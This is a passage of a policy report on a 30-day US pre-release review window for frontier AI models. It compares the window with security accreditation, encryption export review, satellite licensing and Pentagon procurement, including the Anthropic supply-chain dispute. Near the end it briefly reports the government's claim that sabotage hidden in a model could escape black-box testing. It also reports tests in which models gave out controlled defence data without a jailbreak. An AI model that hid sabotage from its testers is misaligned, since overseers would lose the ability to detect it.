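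The argument is much stronger against sudden bans than against the window. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that after June, foreign customers knew an administrative order could remove a hosted American model at any time, usually with no contractual remedy. A bank in Singapore can plan around a month's delay in a model's release more easily than around the sudden loss of a model it already uses. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore non-American models until Washington made its criteria clear.

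Chinese models carry political risks too. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that Beijing could restrict its developers' releases. Users would keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get the next version. By late November, Washington and American companies were tightening Chinese developers' access to chips and to the models they learn from, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. If those measures work, a 30-day wait would hurt American developers less than it would have in May.

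### The case for a common wait

Supporters of the window can argue that it makes competition fairer, because when every developer has to wait, one that spends a month on safety tests doesn't fall behind one that skips them.

A waiting period that applies to every developer can reduce how much of its lead a company loses by delaying a model for safety work. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay might grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Suppose Anthropic had a 60-day lead over a rival that did not choose to delay. Waiting six weeks alone would reduce the lead to 18 days. If every developer had to wait 30 days, and Anthropic could do its safety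 work during that time, the lead would be 48 days. The common rule would therefore reduce the lost lead from 42 days to 12, or by about 70%.

Economic theory gives some support to this view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A laboratory that goes faster improves its chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger. In the main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If only one laboratory slows down, the others slow only partway to that pace, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds them all.

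These figures come from an illustrative scenario that assumes, among other things, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The model also concerns the speed of research, while the window delays only release, and a laboratory can keep training its next system throughout the 30 days. Gan concludes that the September accord won't slow the race, and the same reasoning applies to the window. The window can, however, make careful testing before a release less of a competitive disadvantage.

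Thresholds partly address the complaint about small companies. A start-up whose model falls below the threshold has no obligations to the government, and Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out of the framework. They can sell their products while the leading developers wait, so the rule slightly favours them. It becomes a problem for a company that grows enough that it might cross the threshold, because the company isn't allowed to know where the threshold is.

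Rasser adds that a 30-day review would add little time because it would run largely alongside the tests that developers do anyway. If a developer would have spent 20 days on final testing, the window adds only ten. He also argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review and estimate its cost, whereas the losses from a sudden shutdown have no clear limit. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico in late June that the government's improvised restrictions had produced "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". He was exaggerating a little, and the restrictions soon ended, but companies could not have known at the time that they would end so soon.

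Thirty days is short compared with the 7.2 months in Stern's study, but a medical device can sell for years, while a frontier model is out of date within months. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra after 56 days, so a 30-day wait equals more than half of GPT-5.6's time as the company's best public model. If every rival waits too, a model is released a month later but still has its full time before it is out of date, whereas the developer may lose half of that time if one rival doesn't have to wait.

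The supporters' case is therefore weakest on whether all developers face the same wait. Chinese and open-weight developers are outside the framework, and the order doesn't guarantee that two closed American laboratories will wait equally long. Officials could get close to equal treatment among those laboratories by publishing the start and end dates of each review, without revealing anything about the tests. A developer that waited 45 days while its rival waited ten could then at least ask officials to explain the difference.

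## What security accreditation predicts

For decades, governments have examined the security of some commercial products before letting their own staff, or the operators of critical networks, rely on them. Audits, waiting lists and complaints from this process, called accreditation, support three predictions about the pre-release window. Queues will grow when products arrive faster than assessors can examine them. Approvals will lag behind the version people use. Companies that can pay, or that have a sponsor in government, will do best. All three have happened in at least one accreditation scheme, though officials have fixed some of these problems.

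### FIPS 140 and cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product, such as a phone or a router, that encrypts data. FIPS 140 is the US federal standard for these modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly validate modules against it. Federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext", as if it had never been encrypted.

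A company gives its cryptographic module, design documents and source code to an independent laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the government for review. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, report that in recent years the process could take up to two years, although companies now release new software modules in weeks or months. Most of that time is spent waiting. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that a basic validation took about a year, including two to four months of testing.

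NIST charges a government fee of $16,000 to $19,000 for a full submission in 2026. Laboratories and consultants cost much more, and ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total can easily pass $200,000.

A successful applicant gets a certificate for one version of its module, usually for five years. If it changes the module, it has to submit the change and pay the government $5,500 for a substantial update or $2,500 for a fix to a known vulnerability. The certificate shows that the module meets the standard, but it is not permission to sell it. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, the programme validates modules from any company in any country. Applicants in November 2026 included Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker whose equipment Congress has barred federal agencies from buying.

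### Common Criteria and security products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and NIST founded in 1997, runs the American scheme. Federal policy has required national security systems to use evaluated products since July 2002, according to *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

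The company writes a document describing how its product protects users and pays a commercial laboratory to test those claims. Government validators then check the laboratory's work. NIAP (2023) says 31 nations use the standard under a mutual recognition agreement, so a company doesn't have to repeat the whole process in each country.

*The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cited studies that put a typical evaluation at two years and $250,000. Nearly 20 years later, *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator, still describes evaluations that take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Modern security product certification best practices* (Help Net Security) claims that a laboratory can evaluate a standard network device in 60 days or less if the company has prepared well, but this probably leaves out the months of preparation.

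The resulting certificate means only that one version of the product, set up in one way, met the claims in the company's document, which is less than most buyers would guess. The company can leave popular features out of those claims. It also chooses the laboratory, which gives laboratories a reason not to be too demanding. Patel cites a certified device for entering bank card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire. When the product changes, the company can ask evaluators to check only the changes or pay for a new evaluation.

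Still, the evaluations do find flaws. Companies, laboratories and agencies all told GAO that the process had led to repairs and better development practices. But GAO found that nine years after the scheme began, nobody had measured how effective it was.

### FedRAMP and cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for federal agencies. According to GAO, the Office of Management and Budget established it in 2011 and the General Services Administration manages it. A provider documents its security and hires an outside assessor to check it. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service, and other agencies can reuse the assessment.

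That reuse is the scheme's main achievement. By the end of the 2021 fiscal year, 239 providers had authorisations and agencies had reused them more than 2,700 times, according to figures the U.S. Congress cited in legislation. That is an average of about 11 reuses per provider.

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that estimates of the cost of FedRAMP authorisation varied widely and that actual costs were unclear. FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* gives the range as tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The time it took also varied, partly because a provider usually had to find a willing agency before its review could start.

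FedRAMP deals with updates by requiring providers to keep reporting on their security after authorisation, because cloud services change constantly. This suits modern software much better than the two certificate schemes, where a certificate covers one version, but providers have to pay for the monitoring for as long as they stay in the programme.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre examines only the products of Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied equipment to British telephone and broadband networks. The government wanted to know how risky this was. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), the centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and its indirect parent company is Huawei. Its staff study Huawei's software, including source code, for Britain's National Cyber Security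 Centre. They do this continuously, including when the software changes, so there is no per-product waiting time or fee to compare with those of the other schemes.

Government supervision seems to have kept the UK centre that tests Huawei's products independent of the company, even though Huawei owns it. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

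The board became less confident as the testers improved. Its *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. In 2018, Computer Weekly's *UK alerted to potential cyber risks of Huawei equipment* reported that the centre could do high-quality work on a large scale, but that the board could offer "only limited assurance". In 2019 the board reported further serious faults in Huawei's engineering, and Li and Soo wrote in the South China Morning Post that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. Huawei's software may have got worse, but better testers probably also found faults that had been there all along.

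Finding the faults did not get them fixed. The 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest, and the board had seen nothing that gave it confidence in Huawei's plan to fix the underlying problems. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government's main reason was that new American sanctions would cut off Huawei's supply of chips, so the order did not result directly from the ten years of testing meant to settle whether the equipment was safe to use.

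### Do queues grow?

The FIPS programme offers the best evidence on queues because NIST publishes a list of the modules in process. An archived page shows that NIST acknowledged "a significant backlog" in June 2022. By February 2024 only 19 modules had completed validation under the current version of the standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, about 15 people to handle them, and only seven new validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

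NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows that only 12 of the 183 cryptographic modules in process on 23 November 2026 were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of the 12 had waited less than a month. The other four had waited between 11 and 15 months, and all belong to the SK hynix group, which makes memory chips and storage drives. NIST doesn't start a review until the laboratory has paid the fee, which could explain the long waits. Another 50 modules were waiting for laboratories to answer reviewers' comments, so the government was no longer the only cause of delay.

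Individual modules' histories also suggest that waits got shorter. One Intel module joined the list in June 2025 and waited 250 days for its review, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that the company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026. By mid-November, reviewers had already commented on it and were considering the response to their comments.

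Part of this improvement probably came from checking less. In 2024 the programme started issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. Another testing laboratory, atsec, says in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these carried "reduced assurance" because reviewers examined the modules less rigorously. By late 2024 atsec thought the queue had much improved, but a year later Lawlor thought the interim certificates had done little to shorten waits. By then the programme was planning narrower reviews of some simpler modules.

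The programme has also improved its process. Celi and colleagues blame the delays on too few staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documents. They describe software that alerts a laboratory immediately when something is missing, which NIST is adding to the live system this year. The public figures don't separate the effect of better software from that of lighter reviews, so it is hard to say how much of the speed was gained without reducing scrutiny.

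Common Criteria had a similar staff shortage. GAO reported in 2006 that the number of government validators had fallen. A Gartner analyst told FCW that NIAP had fewer experienced testers and was not replacing those it lost (*GAO*, 2006). In 2007, NIAP announced that it would queue new products until validators became available.

FedRAMP shows that a scheme can also expand quickly. Authorisations at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, according to GAO, and authorisations grew by another 60% between 2019 and 2023. In March 2025 the General Services Administration began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks. The agency has since reported much faster reviews.

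But fifteen of the 24 agencies told GAO in 2019 that they didn't always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 unauthorised services. Slow approval is probably not the only reason, but an official who needs software this month has an obvious motive to skip a process that takes much longer.

### Do approvals lag behind the product?

The evidence for this prediction is stronger. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reported that agencies looking for evaluated products often found only older versions accredited by NIAP, and it quoted a critic who said products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Twenty years later, FIPS validation has the same delay. Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the programming language Go, shipped version 1.26.0 before submitting it for validation, while version 1.0.0 was still under review.

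A certificate can discourage customers from installing security fixes. Patel explains that when a company patches a certified product, customers can either install the patch and no longer run the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Even the shorter check for minor changes usually takes longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues used software to match 5,356 current and expired Common Criteria certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities. For 362 of the certificates, they found at least one flaw in the certified product. Of these flaws, 59% became public after certification. In one case, a company released an update three years after its product was certified to fix three flaws that had been public before certification.

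The matching behind these figures was right about 89% of the time and probably missed many flaws. A flaw that surfaces later also doesn't prove that the evaluators were careless, since some flaws come to light only when someone invents a new method of attack.

In the same data, products certified at higher assurance levels had less severe flaws on average, with a rank correlation of −0.28, but not noticeably fewer of them. Stricter evaluation may have caught the worst problems. Alternatively, companies may seek high levels mainly for simpler products, or those willing to pay for a strict evaluation may write better software anyway.

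### Who gains?

Accreditation favours companies with money, but the effect is smaller than one would expect from the prices. The government fee for a basic FIPS submission doubled from $8,000 in 2020 to $16,000 in 2025, but this is still much less than companies pay laboratories and consultants. A total of $200,000 would be a serious expense for a start-up with five employees, though trivial for Apple.

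Small companies can get around this by building their product on a module that someone else has already validated, as Lawlor recommends. Some small organisations also complete the process themselves. NIST's list includes three modules from the Legion of the Bouncy Castle, an Australian charity that maintains free encryption software.

Sponsorship seems to be a harder barrier than money. Cloud providers told GAO that they had difficulty finding an agency to sponsor them, and agencies said they lacked the staff and funds to do it. Companies that already sold to the government presumably found sponsors more easily than those seeking their first sale. When NIAP started queueing products in 2007, it similarly required detailed letters identifying customers in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. That was a sensible way to ration scarce validators, but it also protected companies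 that already had such customers.

FedRAMP once had a second route, through a joint board of several departments, that did not require a single agency's sponsorship. When the government closed it, companies already in the process faced "indefinite uncertainty" and continuing monitoring costs, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024). Large companies can usually survive a mid-process rule change more easily than small ones. FedRAMP 20x partly fixes the sponsorship problem by letting providers apply without an agency sponsor.

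### How far the comparison holds

The pre-release window differs from these schemes in who has to wait and in what assessors test against.

| Scheme | Who has to wait for the result | Test standard | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Federal agencies that need encryption | Published | A laboratory the company pays, then government reviewers |
| Common Criteria | Operators of national security systems | Published | A laboratory the company pays, then government validators |
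| FedRAMP | Federal agencies | Published | An assessor the company hires, then an agency |
| Huawei centre | Nobody automatically; it informs advice on British networks | Set by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | A Huawei-owned centre under government supervision |
| Pre-release window | All users outside the developer and the government | Classified benchmark | The government |

A company waiting for a FIPS certificate can still sell its product to buyers that don't require one, but a developer in the pre-release window can't sell a covered model to anyone, so each day of waiting costs the developer more. That cost and the 30-day limit make a two-year queue for frontier models very unlikely.

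Backlogs will probably make pre-release reviews less rigorous rather than longer. The FIPS programme responded to its backlog by reviewing modules less rigorously, even though it had no deadline. Officials with 30 days for each model will be under more pressure to do the same. They will have far fewer products to examine, but a few models arriving together can overwhelm a small team, as in the earlier queueing example.

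Some of the remedies for queues will be harder to use for AI models. The FIPS requirements and the Common Criteria tests are public, so a company can find most of its problems before the laboratory does, but a developer can't run a classified benchmark in advance. Publishing the rest of the procedure would still help, since incomplete submissions caused some of the delays in the FIPS programme.

It may not be possible to write a good public standard for frontier models. Patel points out that Common Criteria works by listing what a product should do and checking each item, and nobody can list everything a trained model might do. Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for ways to attack the product, is the part most like the pre-release window. The standard can prescribe a process for this analysis but can't guarantee that evaluators will find an unknown flaw, so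 the result depends heavily on their skill and time. The Huawei centre had both and could still offer only limited assurance, which suggests that a month with a frontier model won't justify much more.

The prediction about lag applies best to frontier models, which change so often that UK AISI's April results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date by May. The dilemma over patches mostly doesn't apply, because the pre-release window produces no certificate that a customer could lose by updating. A law that required a new review for each version could bring the dilemma back, since a developer might delay fixing a safeguard to avoid another wait.

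The prediction about money and sponsors is the weakest. The order charges no fee, and a developer doesn't need an agency to vouch for it, because officials want to see the most capable models whoever makes them. Secure facilities and cleared staff still cost money, though. Sponsors could also start to matter if officials receive more models than they can test and have to decide which to test first. If officials chose as NIAP did in 2007, a developer with Pentagon contracts would go ahead of a newcomer with none.

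## What export review and defence procurement predict

Accreditation mostly affects what governments buy, but American export law can also delay sales to private customers abroad. For some encryption products the delay is 30 days, the same as the limit in the executive order. Companies have dealt with that review for more than 25 years, so it is probably the best guide to how a short wait works once the rules are public.

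### The 30-day encryption review

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sets the rules for exporting encryption products in *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. Companies can classify most ordinary products themselves, export them at once and report them to the bureau. For more sensitive products on a published list, they must file a classification request and wait before exporting.

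The list includes high-capacity network equipment, encryption chips, quantum cryptography and tools for breaking into networks. Those hacking tools are the closest older equivalent of a model like Mythos, though this rule covers them only if they contain encryption.

The company answers a technical questionnaire and submits it online. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews the request. The 30 days start when the bureau's system registers a complete request. If the bureau hasn't refused permission by the end, the company may export by default.

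Officials can weaken that default. They may put a request on "hold without action" while they get more information, and those days don't count towards the 30. They may also ask for technical details after the 30 days, and suspend the company's permission if the company doesn't answer within 14 days. Some exporters seem to have doubted whether it was wise to rely on silence. An old FAQ from the Bureau of Export Administration, as the bureau was then called, includes a question about whether exporting after 30 days without a reply would affect another pending decision about the product.

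Most of the gaps that troubled Heron's developer in the invented timeline have an answer in the encryption rule.

| Question | Encryption review | Pre-release window |
|---|---|---|
| Which products need review? | Those on a published technical list | Models above a classified threshold |
| When do the 30 days start? | When the system registers a complete request | The order has no rule |
| What if officials haven't finished? | The company may export | The order has no rule |
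| Do updates need a new review? | Only if they change the encryption or certain other technical features | The order has no rule |
| Who can have the product during the wait? | American customers, and most customers in allied countries | Only the developer and the government |

The rule also lets an American company share these products with its foreign employees for internal work without review. The June export-control order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, covered the company's foreign staff.

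Officials could copy most of this procedure into the framework without revealing anything about the hacking tests. The rule on updates would be the hardest to copy, because an engineer knows when a new version uses a different encryption method, but a developer may not know that an update has made its model better at hacking until someone tests it. Thirty days also suits encryption because officials mostly read documents, but they can't learn what a frontier model can do from its developer's answers to a questionnaire.

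### How the encryption controls loosened

The 30-day review replaced a much stricter system. Until 1996 the government treated most strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

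President Bill Clinton moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996. At first, officials allowed exports with somewhat stronger keys only if companies promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. By January 2000, officials had dropped that condition and allowed exports of encryption of almost any strength after a review.

The review then shrank. A chart from the Bureau of Industry and Security shows that by 2004 companies could export to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had registered a request. In 2010 the bureau ended the 30-day wait for most mass-market products, keeping it for only a few categories.

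The evidence on lost sales comes mostly from the stricter years. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, put the cost to American companies at a few hundred million dollars a year or more. An industry group predicted losses of up to $60 billion by 2000. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign customers had alternatives. But the count doesn't show who bought those products, and American companies went on to dominate the software market. None of these figures is good evidence about the cost of a 30-day wait during which a company can still sell at home.

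The weak export versions also did harm that the estimates had left out. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use export-grade encryption, years after companies had any legal reason to support it.

If the window develops in the same way, officials will require the wait for fewer and fewer models and exempt allied customers. That seems plausible for models that are no longer the best at hacking, but less likely for the leading ones. Wider sales of strong encryption made the internet safer because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas wider sales of a model that is good at hacking help attackers as well as defenders.

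Export law already lets officials loosen controls when foreign companies sell something comparable. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that officials apply this mechanism item by item, and that its drafters did not have in mind models that can produce new controlled information in many fields.

The same article suggests that export law gives officials more power over developers than the window does. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four American developers each produced information that probably counted as controlled defence data, without any jailbreak. The article argues that the developer is the likely exporter and can be liable even if a user tricks the model. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the recipient's location and nationality, which a model can't reliably check. If this reading is right, officials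 could probably find a possible violation at any leading developer, and a developer that knew this would have another reason to agree to a voluntary request.

### The NSA's review of research papers

The NSA has already tried one voluntary review with no set penalty for refusing. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing work on strong encryption, a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that its members might be breaking export law by discussing this work. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

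The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, asked for talks with academics, and the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would ask for changes if it saw a danger, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Some academics and companies submitted papers to the NSA, and others never did. The NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it saw. It may have been restrained, or the researchers with the most worrying results may not have submitted their papers.

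In 1989 the NSA objected to the publication of a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, and Xerox held it back. But an outside reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The review faded because it could no longer keep research secret once cryptographers were working in many countries and could send a paper to hundreds of colleagues before an official had opened it.

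Export review of papers is a good guide to open-weight models, which developers can also publish worldwide in an afternoon. It is a poor guide to closed models because developers guard the weights closely and can withdraw access after a mistake, while anyone with a paper can leak it by copying a few pages.

The threat behind the request was also weaker than the one AI developers face. Inman warned scientists in 1982 that Congress might restrict them by law if they rejected voluntary review, but Congress never made review of cryptography papers compulsory. Developers considering the pre-release window have already seen the government take a model off the market, and they have far more money at stake than a professor submitting a paper.

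### Licences for imaging satellites

American companies need a Commerce Department licence to operate a private satellite that photographs the Earth. Since July 2020 the licence conditions have depended on who else offers similar images. If a source outside American licensing already offers much the same images, the licence carries only minimal conditions. If only American licensees offer them, the government may also order the company to limit its imaging in a crisis. If nobody offers them, officials may add temporary conditions, which normally end after a year and can last at most three. In 2023 the department dropped 39 of these temporary conditions.

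Before 2020, officials could be very slow to notice foreign competition. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available elsewhere. The Commerce Department kept the limit at two metres until 2020, although a European company had been selling much sharper images for years.

If the pre-release window follows this pattern, officials will eventually relax their demands on models that foreign developers can match, but perhaps late. Satellites take years to build and stay in use for a long time, so a delay of several years was tolerable, but a frontier model may be out of date before officials agree that a rival has caught up.

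Models are also harder to compare than satellites. Officials can compare satellite images by the size of the smallest object each can show. A model's hacking score depends on how much computing power testers give it, so a company that wants a restriction lifted and an official who wants to keep it could each find a test that supports their position. Still, it would be easy to copy the satellite rules in making temporary restrictions lapse unless someone with the authority extends them.

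The government has also restricted access to satellite images without using its licensing powers. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to images of the country from the American satellite Ikonos for about $2 million a month. The company selling the images welcomed the deal.

### How defence buying favours some companies

Frontier models are dual-use products, and the Pentagon buys many of these from ordinary commercial companies. But selling to the Pentagon can be expensive. In 2017 GAO interviewed companies that had avoided defence work. One estimated that a defence proposal had taken 25 full-time employees 12 months and cost millions of dollars, while a commercial proposal had taken three part-time employees two months and cost thousands. GAO chose a small number of companies with complaints, so this example may not be typical.

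GAO found that the number of small businesses with defence contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, although the total value of small businesses' contracts rose. In 2021 the economist Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared winners and losers of Air Force research competitions for small companies. When the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, it often chose companies that had won before, and winning had little effect on their later innovation. When it let companies propose their own ideas, it attracted newer companies, and winners were more likely than losers to get private investment and further military contracts.

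Anthropic's history gives an idea of how long it can take a frontier developer to enter defence procurement. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the company got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 it won approval to handle sensitive unclassified work in the cloud, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

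If a newcomer applied for such a clearance only once its model was ready, the vetting could take 18 times as long as the window itself. The order doesn't require a clearance, but a developer without one would find it hard to discuss classified test results with the people who ran the tests. The large laboratories have mostly solved this problem, since OpenAI, Google and xAI got Pentagon agreements of the same size in 2025.

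Those agreements also count against the prediction that past performance is decisive. None of the four companies was a traditional weapons maker, and xAI was two years old. Officials will find a way to work with a company that has one of the best models. The paperwork probably matters more for a company just behind the leaders, because officials can ignore that company without losing much.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

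A large customer can also punish a supplier, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the most important recent example. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI.

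On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th.

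President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day the Pentagon's negotiator wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about a new contract.

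OpenAI took advantage of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic by announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The contract covered classified systems, according to the Center for American Progress. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but many of OpenAI's staff may have shared his worries. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic when it sued.

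Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had issued supply-chain risk designations under two laws. One designation rested on a general law on federal purchasing, according to an order from the appeals court in Washington quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The other rested on a law for military systems.

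| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions | 8 April: let the designation stand for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
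| Since then | Ruling still in effect when the Washington court ruled | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, but ruled that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but dropped that claim once it was clear that the company had no access to a model the military was running.

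The Washington judges were more favourable to the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought there was enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

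The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to MeriTalk, the split between the courts in April left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. The later rulings seem to leave it in much the same position.

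Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a reasonable case for the Pentagon's original demand, arguing that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good argument for buying from someone else, but it doesn't justify telling other military suppliers, such as a boot maker, to stop using Claude for their accounting.

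### What buying power means for the window

The dispute suggests that a developer that angers officials could lose more than the sales of one model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved a federal project to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

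In the earlier calculation, a forced withdrawal cost a developer $1 billion, and cooperation was cheaper if refusal raised that risk by more than five percentage points. If refusal could trigger a loss of $3 billion, an increase of about 1.7 points would be enough. A developer might then agree to a request even if it thought retaliation very unlikely. The risk also depends on the courts. Anthropic warned in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

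Competition strengthens this pressure. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI's contract soon confirmed this. If the government punished one laboratory for refusing to take part in the window, rivals would probably gain customers, so a joint refusal looks unlikely.

But Anthropic refused and stayed in business, and the government still wanted its best model. By April the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, and White House officials were discussing further work with the company. A buyer has the least power over a supplier whose product nobody else can match, and any developer whose model meets the window's threshold may briefly be in that position.

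The Pentagon dispute also differs from the pre-release window because it was about how the military could use a model it was paying for, and a customer is entitled to a view on that. Under the window, officials can ask a developer to delay sales to everyone else, including people who will never deal with the government. A developer with no federal customers would also have less to fear from the Pentagon, unless officials again told contractors to avoid it and the courts allowed that.

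The court record also gives reason to doubt how much testing can achieve. Before the military uses a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it on realistic tasks without Anthropic's supervision. The government still argued that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why its own testing would miss such sabotage. If the government is right that its testing could miss it, a month of NSA testing can't rule out sabotage in any developer's model.

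Officials' demands on developers may also conflict. In June the Commerce Department wanted Anthropic's models to have stronger restrictions on hacking by the public, while the Pentagon was in court defending a blacklisting that began with its objections to restrictions on military use. These were different restrictions, but a developer that adds a safeguard to satisfy the officials testing its model can't be sure that the officials buying it will approve.

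## How binding windows are designed in China, the EU and US bills

The executive order can omit many details because no law obliges developers to follow it. A law enforced by fines or blocked releases has to be more precise about who tests what, and for how long. China and the European Union already have binding rules, and members of Congress have proposed several for the United States.

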